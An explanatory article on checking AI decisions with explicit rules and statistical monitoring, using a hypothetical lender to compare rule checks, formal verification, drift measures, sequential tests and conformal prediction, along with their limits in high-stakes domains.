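# Checking AI decisions with formal rules and statistical monitoring in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure

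## What it means to verify a decision made by AI

Verifying a decision made by an AI system means checking that the decision is fit to act on, without relying on trust in the system. A decision here is a single output that a person or machine acts on, such as a loan approval, a dose or a command to a valve. The system may be a classifier, which sorts cases into categories; a controller, which turns sensor readings into commands for a machine; or a language model, which drafts the decision in words. All of these learn their behaviour from data, so nobody can tell from their code how they will handle the next case.

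Two kinds of check are common. Statistical monitoring tracks measurements over many decisions to estimate error rates or detect change. Symbolic checking tests one decision against explicit logical or numerical conditions. People loosely call both verification, but the word often has a stricter sense in computer science. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, associate it with a mathematical guarantee over all possible inputs, whereas Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, use "runtime verification" for the analysis of a single execution of a system. A vendor who calls an AI product "verified" could mean any of these.

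### One lender, 10,000 decisions

A hypothetical lender uses a model to make 10,000 loan decisions a month. The lender's policy forbids approving any applicant whose debt payments exceed 40% of verified income, a limit chosen for illustration and not taken from any regulation. In March, the model approves 6,000 applications, and the approved applicants' debt payments average 30% of income.

A statistical monitor compares these totals, the 60% approval rate and the 30% average, with February's figures. Once borrowers have had time to repay or default, it also compares outcomes with predictions. If one approved applicant's payments take 55% of income instead of the average 30%, the March average rises by 25/6,000, or about 0.004 of a percentage point. An alarm sensitive enough to detect that change would go off every month. Sixty such approvals, one in every hundred, would raise the average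 by only a quarter of a percentage point. Formal tests for drift (a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs) are more sensitive than a comparison of two averages, but they also pool many cases. The lender could have the monitor count breaches of the 40% limit directly, but it would first have to test every file against the limit, which is the other kind of check.

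A rule check needs only the applicant's file, without other files or any history. If the applicant earns 4,000 a month and owes 2,200, the debt exceeds the limit of 1,600 (40% of income), and a program can block the approval before any money leaves the bank. However, the check doesn't cover most of what the lender cares about. The policy restricts only approvals, so all 4,000 refusals pass, including any that turned away sound borrowers, and a model that refused everyone would comply fully. A borrower whose debt is 39% of income passes but may still default. The result also depends on the income figure in the file being accurate.

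The condition in this example is a symbolic constraint, or rule for short: an explicit logical or numerical condition that a decision must meet and that a program can check. Written out, it is

$$\text{approve} \Rightarrow \text{income is verified} \;\wedge\; \text{payments} \le 0.40 \times \text{income}$$

The yes-or-no statements in the formula, such as "income is verified", are predicates. The formula is slightly stricter than the policy, which does not specify what should happen when no verified income exists. Somebody had to decide, and chose to block the loan.

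A lender's specification is the whole set of rules against which it checks its decisions. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish a specification, which is a piece of text, from the property it describes, which is the set of desired behaviours. A program can check decisions only against the text. One property can have many specifications, and when the text is in English, it may not be clear which property it describes.

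A runtime check runs on a live decision, before or as the decision takes effect. When the lender applies one to a neural network's output, the network and the check form a simple neuro-symbolic system, meaning one that combines a learned neural model with explicit rules or logical reasoning.

Loan limits are easy to verify because the check only compares two numbers. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, contrasts "logs are retained for twenty-four months", which a few lines of code can settle, with "the disclosure is adequate", which no code can. Systems built on language models face many criteria of the second kind. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about eligibility for benefits. One check is whether each reply cites the regulation it applies, and another is whether it avoids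 committing to a determination. An agent, a language model that takes actions by itself, may be subject to hundreds of such criteria, and an auditor needs a separate verdict on each. The paper assumes that people have already broken the source rules into small questions that can be answered from the record of the agent's actions, and it excludes rules for which that record is not enough.

### Three questions

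The loan example involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model is accurate on average, whether it satisfies some property for every input, and whether this one decision is acceptable.

Average accuracy is the share of decisions a model got right, which a lender can measure by comparing decisions with outcomes over many past files. A model with high average accuracy can still break rules that everybody knows. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues describe six state-of-the-art neural networks that label vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in driving video. A list of 243 logical requirements defines which labels can go together; for example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Whatever confidence threshold the researchers set for attaching a label, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one requirement.

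Their medical case is closer to a loan score. They used records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, within two, and so on up to ten. The risk within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within nine. Yet for over 99% of patients, the neural networks gave a lower risk at some longer horizon, and so did the XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees. For logistic regression and random forests, which are older and simpler methods, the share was about 20%. The count includes drops of any size, and each horizon had its own model, trained separately with nothing to keep its predictions consistent with the others. The 99% therefore measures how common the inconsistency was, not how much harm it would do. Better performance did not mean fewer violations. Random forests had the lowest score at the five-year horizon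 and the fewest violations, so a buyer could not have used that score to tell which of these models broke the rule less often.

A property for every input is a matter of proof. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the usual form: for a network $f$, a set of admissible inputs $X$ and an output property $\psi$, establish that

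$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

For the lender, $X$ would be every possible file in which payments exceed 40% of verified income, and $\psi$ would be "the output is a refusal". A test covers only one of these files. In practice, a verifier, the program that attempts the proof, searches for a counterexample, which here is a file in $X$ that the model would approve. If the verifier can show that none exists, the property holds.

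Proving that a neural network satisfies a property for every input is possible for some networks but remains hard for the ones people most want to use. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the problem open in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on the annual contest between verifiers. One contest problem involves a network that predicts power flows on an electricity grid. The verifier must prove that, under small changes in demand, the worst breach of limits such as line capacity stays within a tolerance. Another involves an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, the team that set the problem cut the networks down to two or three layers because larger ones are so difficult to verify. Many of the contest's properties also cover only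 small changes to the pixels of one particular picture, so "every input" often means every slightly altered version of that picture.

Language models are even harder to verify because their inputs are strings of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten pieces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model and must never certify a false claim may, in the worst case, have to try a number of inputs proportional to that total. The way around this is to restrict the inputs to a set with a compact logical description, such as forms with fixed fields, but free text from a customer has no such description.

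A proof about a model, where one is available, does not establish that the model performs well. The two cut-down transformers in the contest sort small pictures into ten categories with about 60% accuracy. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study in automated drug delivery, trained a neural network to meet a formal dosing specification. The paper states that it did not evaluate the network's performance because its aim was to show that such training is possible, so a hospital would still need to know whether the doses treat patients.

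A runtime check tests whether a single decision is acceptable, to the extent that the rules express what "acceptable" means. Bartocci and colleagues note that such a check gives very precise information about the execution it examines but has limited coverage. When the decision on one applicant's file passes, the lender learns nothing about the decision on the next applicant's.

If the lender had a proof that its model never approves above 40%, every file would comply. The lender can get much the same guarantee with less work by releasing no approval until it has passed a check. The lending process as a whole then complies on every input, even if the model keeps proposing forbidden loans. This holds only if the check runs every time on correct data and the fallback (what the process does when a check stops a decision) is itself acceptable. Sending the file to a loan officer is usually acceptable,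 but in a water plant, holding a valve where it is may be as dangerous as moving it.

### Where the two kinds of check come from

In industry, inspecting single items is an older practice than statistical monitoring. When Walter Shewhart joined the inspection department of Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, in 1918, quality work meant examining finished products and removing the defective ones. According to NIST, the US standards institute, Shewhart was the first to apply the new statistical methods to quality control, in a memorandum of 16 May 1924 that sketched a modern control chart. He published a book on the subject in 1931. A control chart plots a measured quantity over time between an upper and a lower limit, and a point outside the limits prompts a search for the cause. The chart is used to assess the process, not individual telephone parts. Monitoring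 a model's approval rate month by month applies the same idea to loans.

Rules entered AI through the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs in which engineers wrote down a specialist's knowledge as if-then statements. Such a program decides by its rules, so there is no separate model to check. But the rules were laborious to write, and the program could behave badly in cases its writers had not foreseen. Rehan (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, notes that rule-based systems remain central in safety-critical domains but are still brittle and scale poorly.

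Bartocci and colleagues date runtime verification, the field concerned with checking a running program against written requirements, to a workshop in 2001, though monitoring itself is much older. In May of that year Havelund and Rosu (2001), in *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer*, described a tool built at NASA's Ames Research Center and defined the approach roughly as "combining testing and formal methods". Their group's own proof tools could handle programs with a few million states but failed on larger ones, while ordinary testing scaled well but could not express high-level logical requirements. Their tool inserted code that made a program emit events as it ran, and a separate observer compared those events with the requirements, including requirements about their order. In a trial on 90,000 lines of control software for a rover, a built-in deadlock detector found a potential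 deadlock, a state in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, that testing had missed. The detector was the only check the team had switched on, and nobody had written a requirement for the rover.

In *Logic and Neural Networks*, the report of a research seminar held in February 2025, Belle, Benedikt and colleagues trace the idea of combining rules with learned models to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and credit its revival to the success of deep learning. Researchers now use logic to state safety properties, supplement scarce training data, and explain what a network does. One popular method adds a penalty for broken rules to the quantity that training minimises. According to the report, the resulting network balances data against rules and is not guaranteed to obey the rules. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) treats assurance that systems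 meet stated requirements as a core part of the field, and its cost and limits as an open challenge.

### When a domain is high-stakes

A film recommender that is wrong one time in a hundred is a good product. At the same rate, the lender would get 100 files wrong in a month, each affecting a particular person. Guo and colleagues define high-stakes AI by harm that is tangible and irreversible, rather than mere dissatisfaction, and their examples include credit scoring, insurance underwriting, robotic surgery and industrial control. But a lender can reconsider a refusal, so "irreversible" in the strict sense doesn't fit lending well. The examples fit better if a domain counts as high-stakes when a wrong decision can cause harm that is severe or hard to reverse, or when the law can hold someone to account for a single case.

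The legal part of that definition separates lending from film recommendation most sharply. Rhodes, who works for a company in the field, argues that regulators' rules apply to each action separately, so a firm has to show that a particular recommendation on a particular account met the rule that governs it, and a good overall record is no defence. This argument is convincing for rules like the 40% limit, but less so for fairness. Equalised odds, which Guo and colleagues mention among the goals of an audit, requires a model to make errors at the same rates for different groups of people, so it cannot be met or broken in a single file. A lender subject to both kinds of obligation has to check individual files and also each month's decisions as a whole.

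## Statistical monitoring and what it can guarantee

The conclusions a statistical monitor's estimate can support depend on which decisions it includes, which assumptions about them the calculation requires, and how long the data take to arrive. Only some of the common methods offer a mathematical guarantee.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The most direct method is to wait until borrowers have repaid or defaulted, then count the wrong predictions. Researchers call this outcome a label. If the lender has labels for 2,000 loans and 100 of the predictions were wrong, the error rate is 5%, give or take about one percentage point.

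*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that labels, the true outcomes used to check a model's decisions, can take 30 to 180 days to arrive for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. A consumer lender's error rate computed today therefore describes loans made a year or more ago. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated an alarm that goes off when a model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) falls more than 5% below its starting level. With immediate labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several steps, and with labels a month late, it never went off. That last result was almost inevitable because a month took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps. But a lender that writes three-year loans and replaces its model every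 two years has much the same problem, because it replaces each model before the loans that model approved reach full term.

Delay alone only makes the estimate out of date. A bigger problem is that the lender never learns whether the 4,000 applicants it refused would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) distinguishes the two situations. If neither the model's decision nor the outcome affects which labels arrive or when, the measured error rate only lags. If labels arrive only for the cases the model approved, the rate is biased, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of the people it approves and 30% of those it refuses. The lender then measures an error rate of 5%, although the true rate across all applicants is 15%.

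The lender can remove this bias with a random audit, in which it approves a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse and sees who repays. Because the sample is random, the estimate is right on average, though noisy if the sample is small. The audit costs the lender money through extra defaults. The lender's policy forbids lending to anyone above the 40% limit, so the audit cannot include those applicants.

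Even with complete labels, a change in the mix of outcomes can raise the error rate without the model deteriorating. Suppose a credit model catches 60% of the borrowers who will default and clears 95% of those who will repay. When 5% of borrowers default, its error rate is 6.75%. If a recession raises defaults to 20%, the error rate rises to 12%, although the model is as accurate as before on each group. Prati and de Faria therefore track the rates for the two groups separately. In their tests on synthetic data and four real datasets, a monitor based on the separate rates raised no excess false alarms when only the mix of outcomes changed, but monitors based on the overall error rate did.

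If a model outputs probabilities, the lender can check its calibration by grouping loans by predicted risk and comparing each group's predicted default rate with the actual one. Among 500 loans with a predicted risk of 10%, the lender expects 50 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 70 defaults would be strong evidence that the predictions are too low. A well-calibrated model can still be useless for deciding whom to approve. For example, if 5% of borrowers default, a model that assigns every applicant a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish safer applicants from riskier ones.

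### Control charts and continuous watching

Suppose the lender keeps a control chart of its approval rate, which has long been 60%. If its decisions are independent, the rate over 10,000 applications varies from month to month with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.49 \text{ percentage points}$$

The usual limits are three standard deviations on either side, here 58.5% and 61.5%. A stable process falls outside them about once in 370 months. Real approval rates also move with the seasons and the economy, so a sensible lender would widen the limits to fit its own past variation. The chart needs no labels and is ready at the end of the month, but a point outside the limits only shows that something unusual happened to the approval rate. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025), from American Express, adapts the same family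 of methods to detect drift in very large datasets whose labels arrive late, with supporting evidence from numerical simulations.

The more often a lender tests for changes, the more false alarms it gets. If it runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each month's new data, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 46%, even when nothing has changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed the same effect by recomputing a standard confidence bound, designed to be wrong 10% of the time, as new data arrived. The share of runs in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the allowance for false alarms among all the tests keeps the overall rate within its intended limit, but makes real changes slower to detect.

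Their alternative is a sequential test, which stays valid however often anyone looks at it. Before deployment, the lender uses labelled cases to compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the model's error rate. After deployment, it updates a lower bound $L_t$ on the new error rate as each label arrives, using a formula that holds at all times at once. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

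where $\varepsilon$ is the increase the lender is willing to tolerate. If the error rate never rises by more than $\varepsilon$, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most a chosen level $\delta$, such as 5%. The proof requires independent cases but allows their distribution to keep changing. It also tests for harm directly, so a change that leaves the error rate alone should not trigger it.

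This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. When conditions keep changing, it applies to the average error since deployment, which can hide a recent decline. Suppose a model handles the same number of loans each month, and its error rate is 5% for 24 months and then jumps to 15%. If the alarm is set to detect a rise of more than five points, the average since deployment must pass 10% before there is a rise to detect, and it takes another 24 months to reach that level.

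Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests signals a change. This detects a late decline faster, but false alarms will eventually happen, and the theory guarantees only that the average wait for one is at least $1/\delta$ steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected detection delay is shorter when the increase in error is larger.

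### Testing for changed inputs

Applications arrive years before outcomes do, so many lenders monitor the applications. A common measure in credit is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts applicants into bands and compares each band's share in a reference period, $e_i$, with its current share, $a_i$:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

The table below applies it to all the lender's applicants, approved or not, with invented figures.

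| Debt payments as a share of income | February | March | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| 20–30% | 35% | 30% | 0.008 |
| 30–40% | 25% | 28% | 0.003 |
| Over 40% | 15% | 22% | 0.027 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.049 |

Solozobov gives a PSI of 0.2 as a common industry threshold for drift and raises it to 0.25 for credit. The share of applicants over the policy limit has risen by almost half, but the PSI is only a quarter of the lower threshold. If that share had doubled to 30%, with the other bands at 15%, 28% and 27%, the PSI would have been 0.17, still too low to trigger an alarm.

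The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test leads to the opposite conclusion on the same data. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In February, 60% of applicants had payments of up to 30% of income, and in March only 50% did, so the statistic is at least 0.10. With 10,000 applicants in each month, anything above about 0.019 is significant at the 5% level. The two results are compatible because the PSI threshold is a rule of thumb for how large a change must be to matter, while the KS test checks for any change at all and, with enough data, will detect trivial ones. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test result was highly significant but none was operationally meaningful.

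Neither result shows that the lender's decisions got worse. If the model correctly refuses all the additional applicants above 40%, its decisions are as good as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate a case in which one of two classes shrinks from 70% of the data to 30%, but the classes are so far apart that a good model still tells them apart. The results also don't show which decisions are wrong. The PSI uses only the total in each band. The lender could pull the 2,200 files in the band that grew, but the model may have handled nearly all of them correctly.

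Solozobov's own experiment shows that these alarms can stay on for years, which makes them no help in deciding when to act. He trained a simple model on loans that the US platform Lending Club made in 2008 and monitored it on loans made up to 2018, using 1.37 million loans in total. The PSI for the borrowers' characteristics was already 0.51 in 2009, twice his threshold, and reached 1.96 in 2018. His combined alarm, based on four measures, was at "critical" in all eight years from 2011 to 2018. He describes this as a stress test, since a real lender would have updated the model.

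The measures can also miss changes that make the model's predictions less accurate. In another run, he left the applications alone and reversed the recorded outcome, repaid or defaulted, for up to 25% of loans. None of the four measures moved, because they depend only on the applications and the model's predictions, and he had changed neither. This only confirms that the code works as intended, but the same reasoning applies to any monitor that uses inputs and predictions alone. If a large local employer is about to close, applicants may look the same on paper as last year's but default far more often, and the lender will find out only from the defaults.

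### Unfamiliar inputs and conformal prediction

Two statistical methods do produce a result for a single case. The simpler one is an out-of-distribution detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs. It scores each new file by its distance from the training data, for example from the most similar past applicants. The lender sets a threshold using ordinary files that it held back from training, perhaps so that 99% of them score below it. The lender can then expect false flags on about 1% of similar files, or 100 a month. It can't make a comparable estimate of how many unfamiliar files the detector will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of them. A flag also doesn't show that the model is wrong about a file, and the model may still be wrong about files that aren't flagged.

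Conformal prediction comes with a stronger guarantee. Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set it out in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For the lender, the steps are:

1. Set aside $n$ loans with known outcomes that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
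2. Score each one by how badly the model did. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave a borrower an 80% chance of repaying, the score is 0.2 if she repaid and 0.8 if she defaulted.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
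4. For a new applicant, include in the set every outcome whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate of 10%, the formula gives $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a predicted default risk of 10% gets the set {repay}. One with a risk of 40% gets {repay, default}. The prediction is then ambiguous at this level of confidence, and the lender might send the case to a loan officer.

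The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{the set contains the true outcome}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

provided the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The proof is short. Put the new applicant's score together with the 99 old ones. If all 100 cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls at or below the 90th smallest old score whenever its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. (Ties can only raise this.) The argument doesn't require a good model. A poor one simply produces larger sets. It does require enough calibration cases: for a miss rate of 0.5%, the formula asks for the 100th of 99 scores, and the only safe set is one that includes every outcome.

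The 90% is an average in two ways. First, it is an average over all the calibration samples the lender might have drawn. With samples of 99 cases, the long-run coverage (how often the set contains the truth) varies from sample to sample around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 9,999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

The coverage guarantee also averages over applicants. For the model that gives everyone a default risk of 5%, in a population where 5% default, a typical calibration sample produces the prediction set {repay} for every applicant. Coverage is 95%, which is above the target, but the set is wrong for every borrower who defaults. A lender can avoid this by calibrating separately for each outcome or group, if it has enough cases of each.

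Exchangeability is hard for a lender to satisfy. Its calibration cases are loans it approved at least a year ago, while its new cases are all of today's applicants, including the kind it used to refuse. Both drift since those loans were made and the lender's selection of whom to approve break the condition. Without exchangeability, coverage is no longer guaranteed, though it may still hold up. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this with a related method on small photographs, building prediction sets designed to miss the true label at most 10% of the time and then adding artificial fog at three levels. Only the thickest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than their tolerance of five percentage points. They could measure this because they had the true labels, but a lender would have to wait to see whether its borrowers repaid.

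The methods differ in what they establish, and none of them establishes that one particular decision is right:

| Method | What it establishes | Main assumption | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tracking | Error rate over a group of decisions | Labelled decisions represent the rest | Until outcomes arrive |
| Calibration check | Match between predicted and actual risk, group by group | Labelled decisions represent the rest | Until outcomes arrive |
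| Control chart | Whether a period's figure is outside normal variation | The reference period was stable | End of the period, if the figure needs no outcomes |
| PSI | Size of the change in the mix of inputs, with no error guarantee | The bands and threshold suit the use | End of the period |
| KS test | Whether inputs differ between two periods, with a set false-alarm rate | Independent cases, and a single test | End of the period |
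| Sequential test | A limit on ever raising a false alarm about average error | Independent cases with representative labels | Until outcomes arrive and evidence builds up |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | False-flag rate on ordinary cases | Held-back cases resemble today's ordinary ones | None |
| Conformal prediction | Share of sets that contain the truth | Old and new cases are exchangeable | None for a new case, but calibration needs past outcomes |

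### Monitoring with few or no labels

Late and missing labels get little attention in the literature on monitoring. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry writing, found that more than a third of the stated goals concerned detecting drops in performance or evaluating quality continuously. Monitoring without labels made up 2.5% of those stated goals, and monitoring with limited labels made up 0.8%.

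*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for when few labels are available. A second model guesses the missing labels, and the true labels are used to correct the guesses. Suppose the guesses give an error rate of 8% on 1,500 unlabelled cases, and 6% on 100 labelled cases where the true rate is 9%. The guessed rate is three percentage points too low on the labelled cases, so the corrected estimate is 11%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the guesses are, and better guesses make it less noisy. Using it in a sequential test preserves the limit on false alarms.

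The gain in speed was modest. In a test on images that grew steadily noisier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, the error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a test that used only the labelled cases. A method that used no labels never raised it. The default setting in these experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is high for a monitor that might shut a system down. The approach suits a hospital that can pay a specialist to label a few scans each day, but it is less useful to the lender, which can't find out the outcome of a three-year loan in its first month.

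Other researchers try to do without labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) aims to detect only changes that increase a model's errors, while controlling the false-alarm rate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to detect failures, and proves that, under certain assumptions, its method seldom flags harmless changes and reliably flags harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues object that guarantees for label-free methods depend on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are hard to validate. This seems right, because when outcomes change but inputs and predictions stay the same, as with Solozobov's reversed outcomes, a label-free method has to rely on an assumption about the outcomes.

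The same weakness affects a method more widely used in industry, which estimates a model's accuracy from the model's stated confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that calibration deteriorates when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and that the estimate is then typically too high. Prati and de Faria use a more careful version. They count each pending case according to the model's calibrated probabilities, then replace this with the true label when it arrives. In some real settings, this recovered the share of positive cases the model caught but only partly corrected other measures, including precision. Lenders have no outcomes with which to check the calibration for applicants they always refuse.

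### What practitioners report

In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked people who run and study AI systems what makes monitoring difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) reports the answers. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies with 33 attendees, one for outside experts with 26, and a larger one with 157. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but these figures add up to 216. Rao, Keller and colleagues focus mainly on generative AI but consider the ideas relevant to other kinds.

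They sort monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure delivers a consistent service. Human factors monitoring examines the quality and transparency of the system's interactions with people. Security monitoring looks for vulnerability to attack and misuse, and compliance monitoring looks for departures from laws and standards. Large-scale impacts monitoring looks for wide effects on human flourishing. Most of the methods described above are functionality monitoring.

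Attendees were still asking basic questions about drift, such as how to detect "when a model becomes stale" and how to monitor drift when the monitoring itself prompts frequent changes to the system. They also wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for deviation that would trigger a review. They reported a "lack of high-quality ground truth datasets for performance measurement", where ground truth means the correct answers used to judge a system. One of the reviewed papers adds that true labels after deployment are often late, costly or unavailable.

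Trust in the methods was low too. One attendee described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and another asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Some organisations had no clear plan for responding to the anomalies they detected.

These remarks come from workshop notes and were mostly made by people with a professional interest in the subject, so they don't show how common each problem is. They are consistent with the technical literature, though. The PSI needs a threshold, the control chart a stable reference period and the sequential test a tolerance, and there is little guidance on how to choose them. Rao and colleagues also noticed that people mostly wanted to know how to monitor functionality, but were more often unsure what to monitor for compliance, the category where the lender's 40% limit would belong.

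## Why statistical monitoring alone is judged insufficient

None of the statistical methods can establish that a particular decision is right, and some researchers conclude that high-stakes systems also need explicit rules. Guo and colleagues argue that after-the-fact statistics and procedural checklists are not enough to govern autonomous agents, and that "99% safe" is not safe enough if the hundredth case can injure someone. Under standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, an auditor can confirm that a company has a risk process without examining what its model decides. Guo and colleagues call such superficial audits "audit washing". They propose building AI systems around explicit rules, so that an auditor can prove that a system obeys them, trace the reasoning behind a decision, and correct a fault without retraining the model.

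Guo and colleagues state in their survey that statistical monitoring alone is insufficient, but they don't test this. They kept 150 of the 191 distinct records that their search returned, and included a paper only if it proposed or evaluated a neuro-symbolic system. A study that succeeded with statistical methods alone could not have qualified. The journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* lists the survey as under review.

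Much of the evidence they collect in favour of rules is itself statistical. One system they describe, SELP, plans tasks for drones and robot arms and removes any step that would break a rule about the order of events. They write that it never generates unsafe plans, but they also report a safety rate of 95.2% for drone navigation. Both claims can be true if the guarantee covers only the rules as SELP formalised them. SELP translated English instructions into logic correctly 98% of the time, so translation errors would explain part of the gap.

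The argument has five premises. Some of them show that a lender needs rules, and others show only that it needs better statistics.

### Failures too rare to measure

Suppose the lender wants to show that a severe failure happens in fewer than one decision in a million. It examines $n$ independent decisions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

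$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The lender needs about 3 million decisions without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 1 million. At 10,000 decisions a month, that takes 25 years, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million decisions. A year of 120,000 decisions without a failure brings the bound down only to 1 in 40,000.

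Engineers made this argument about ordinary software long before anyone applied it to AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10 billion hours, so a tester watching one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait is still 114 years.

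Finding and fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data on six experimental programs from which researchers had removed faults one by one, and extrapolated the improvement in reliability to the required level. They estimated that, for one of the programs, finding the last fault that had to be removed to reach that level would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

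$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. Anyone who wants to be confident of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test essentially needs to have that confidence before the test starts.

Many systems don't need to be this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. For the lender, one failure in a million decisions means one failure in about eight years, and if that failure is an ordinary bad loan, nobody needs to rule it out. Such high reliability matters when a single failure is catastrophic, or when a system runs at a scale where rare failures add up. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at a rate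 of one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours, 1,000 aircraft operating over 30 years have about a 10% probability of at least one such failure.

Butler and Finelli also concede that testers can measure extreme reliability if a system receives inputs rarely and each test is quick. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second to 16 days for one that handles one input a month. A loan model also receives inputs comparatively rarely. At a tenth of a second per file, it could score 3 million files in three and a half days, and a program could count how many of the approvals broke the 40% limit.

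However, the files would have to resemble the applications the model will actually receive, and the lender gets only 10,000 of those a month. Invented files can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. And if no program can recognise the failure, as when the model approves someone who will default, the lender also has to wait for the outcomes.

The safety profession still uses statistical testing despite these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends such testing at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

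Neither of the 1993 papers shows that rules would do better. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs can contain errors, and that even a correct proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but no such problems existed yet. A program that compares a debt with 40% of an income seems a good candidate today because an engineer can read and understand all of it. The premise therefore supports using rules for severe failures that a short program can recognise. For other rare failures, it shows only that nobody can measure them.

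### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Lenders wait a year or more to learn who defaults, and they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Similarly, once a patient has received one drug, doctors can't observe how she would have responded to another. A rule check avoids the wait because it doesn't use the outcome.

The lender presumably set the limit because it believes that heavily indebted borrowers default more often, but checking decisions against the limit doesn't test that belief. If the lender enforces the limit strictly and refuses everyone above 40%, it collects no repayment records for such borrowers and can't find out whether a limit of 45% would have been just as safe.

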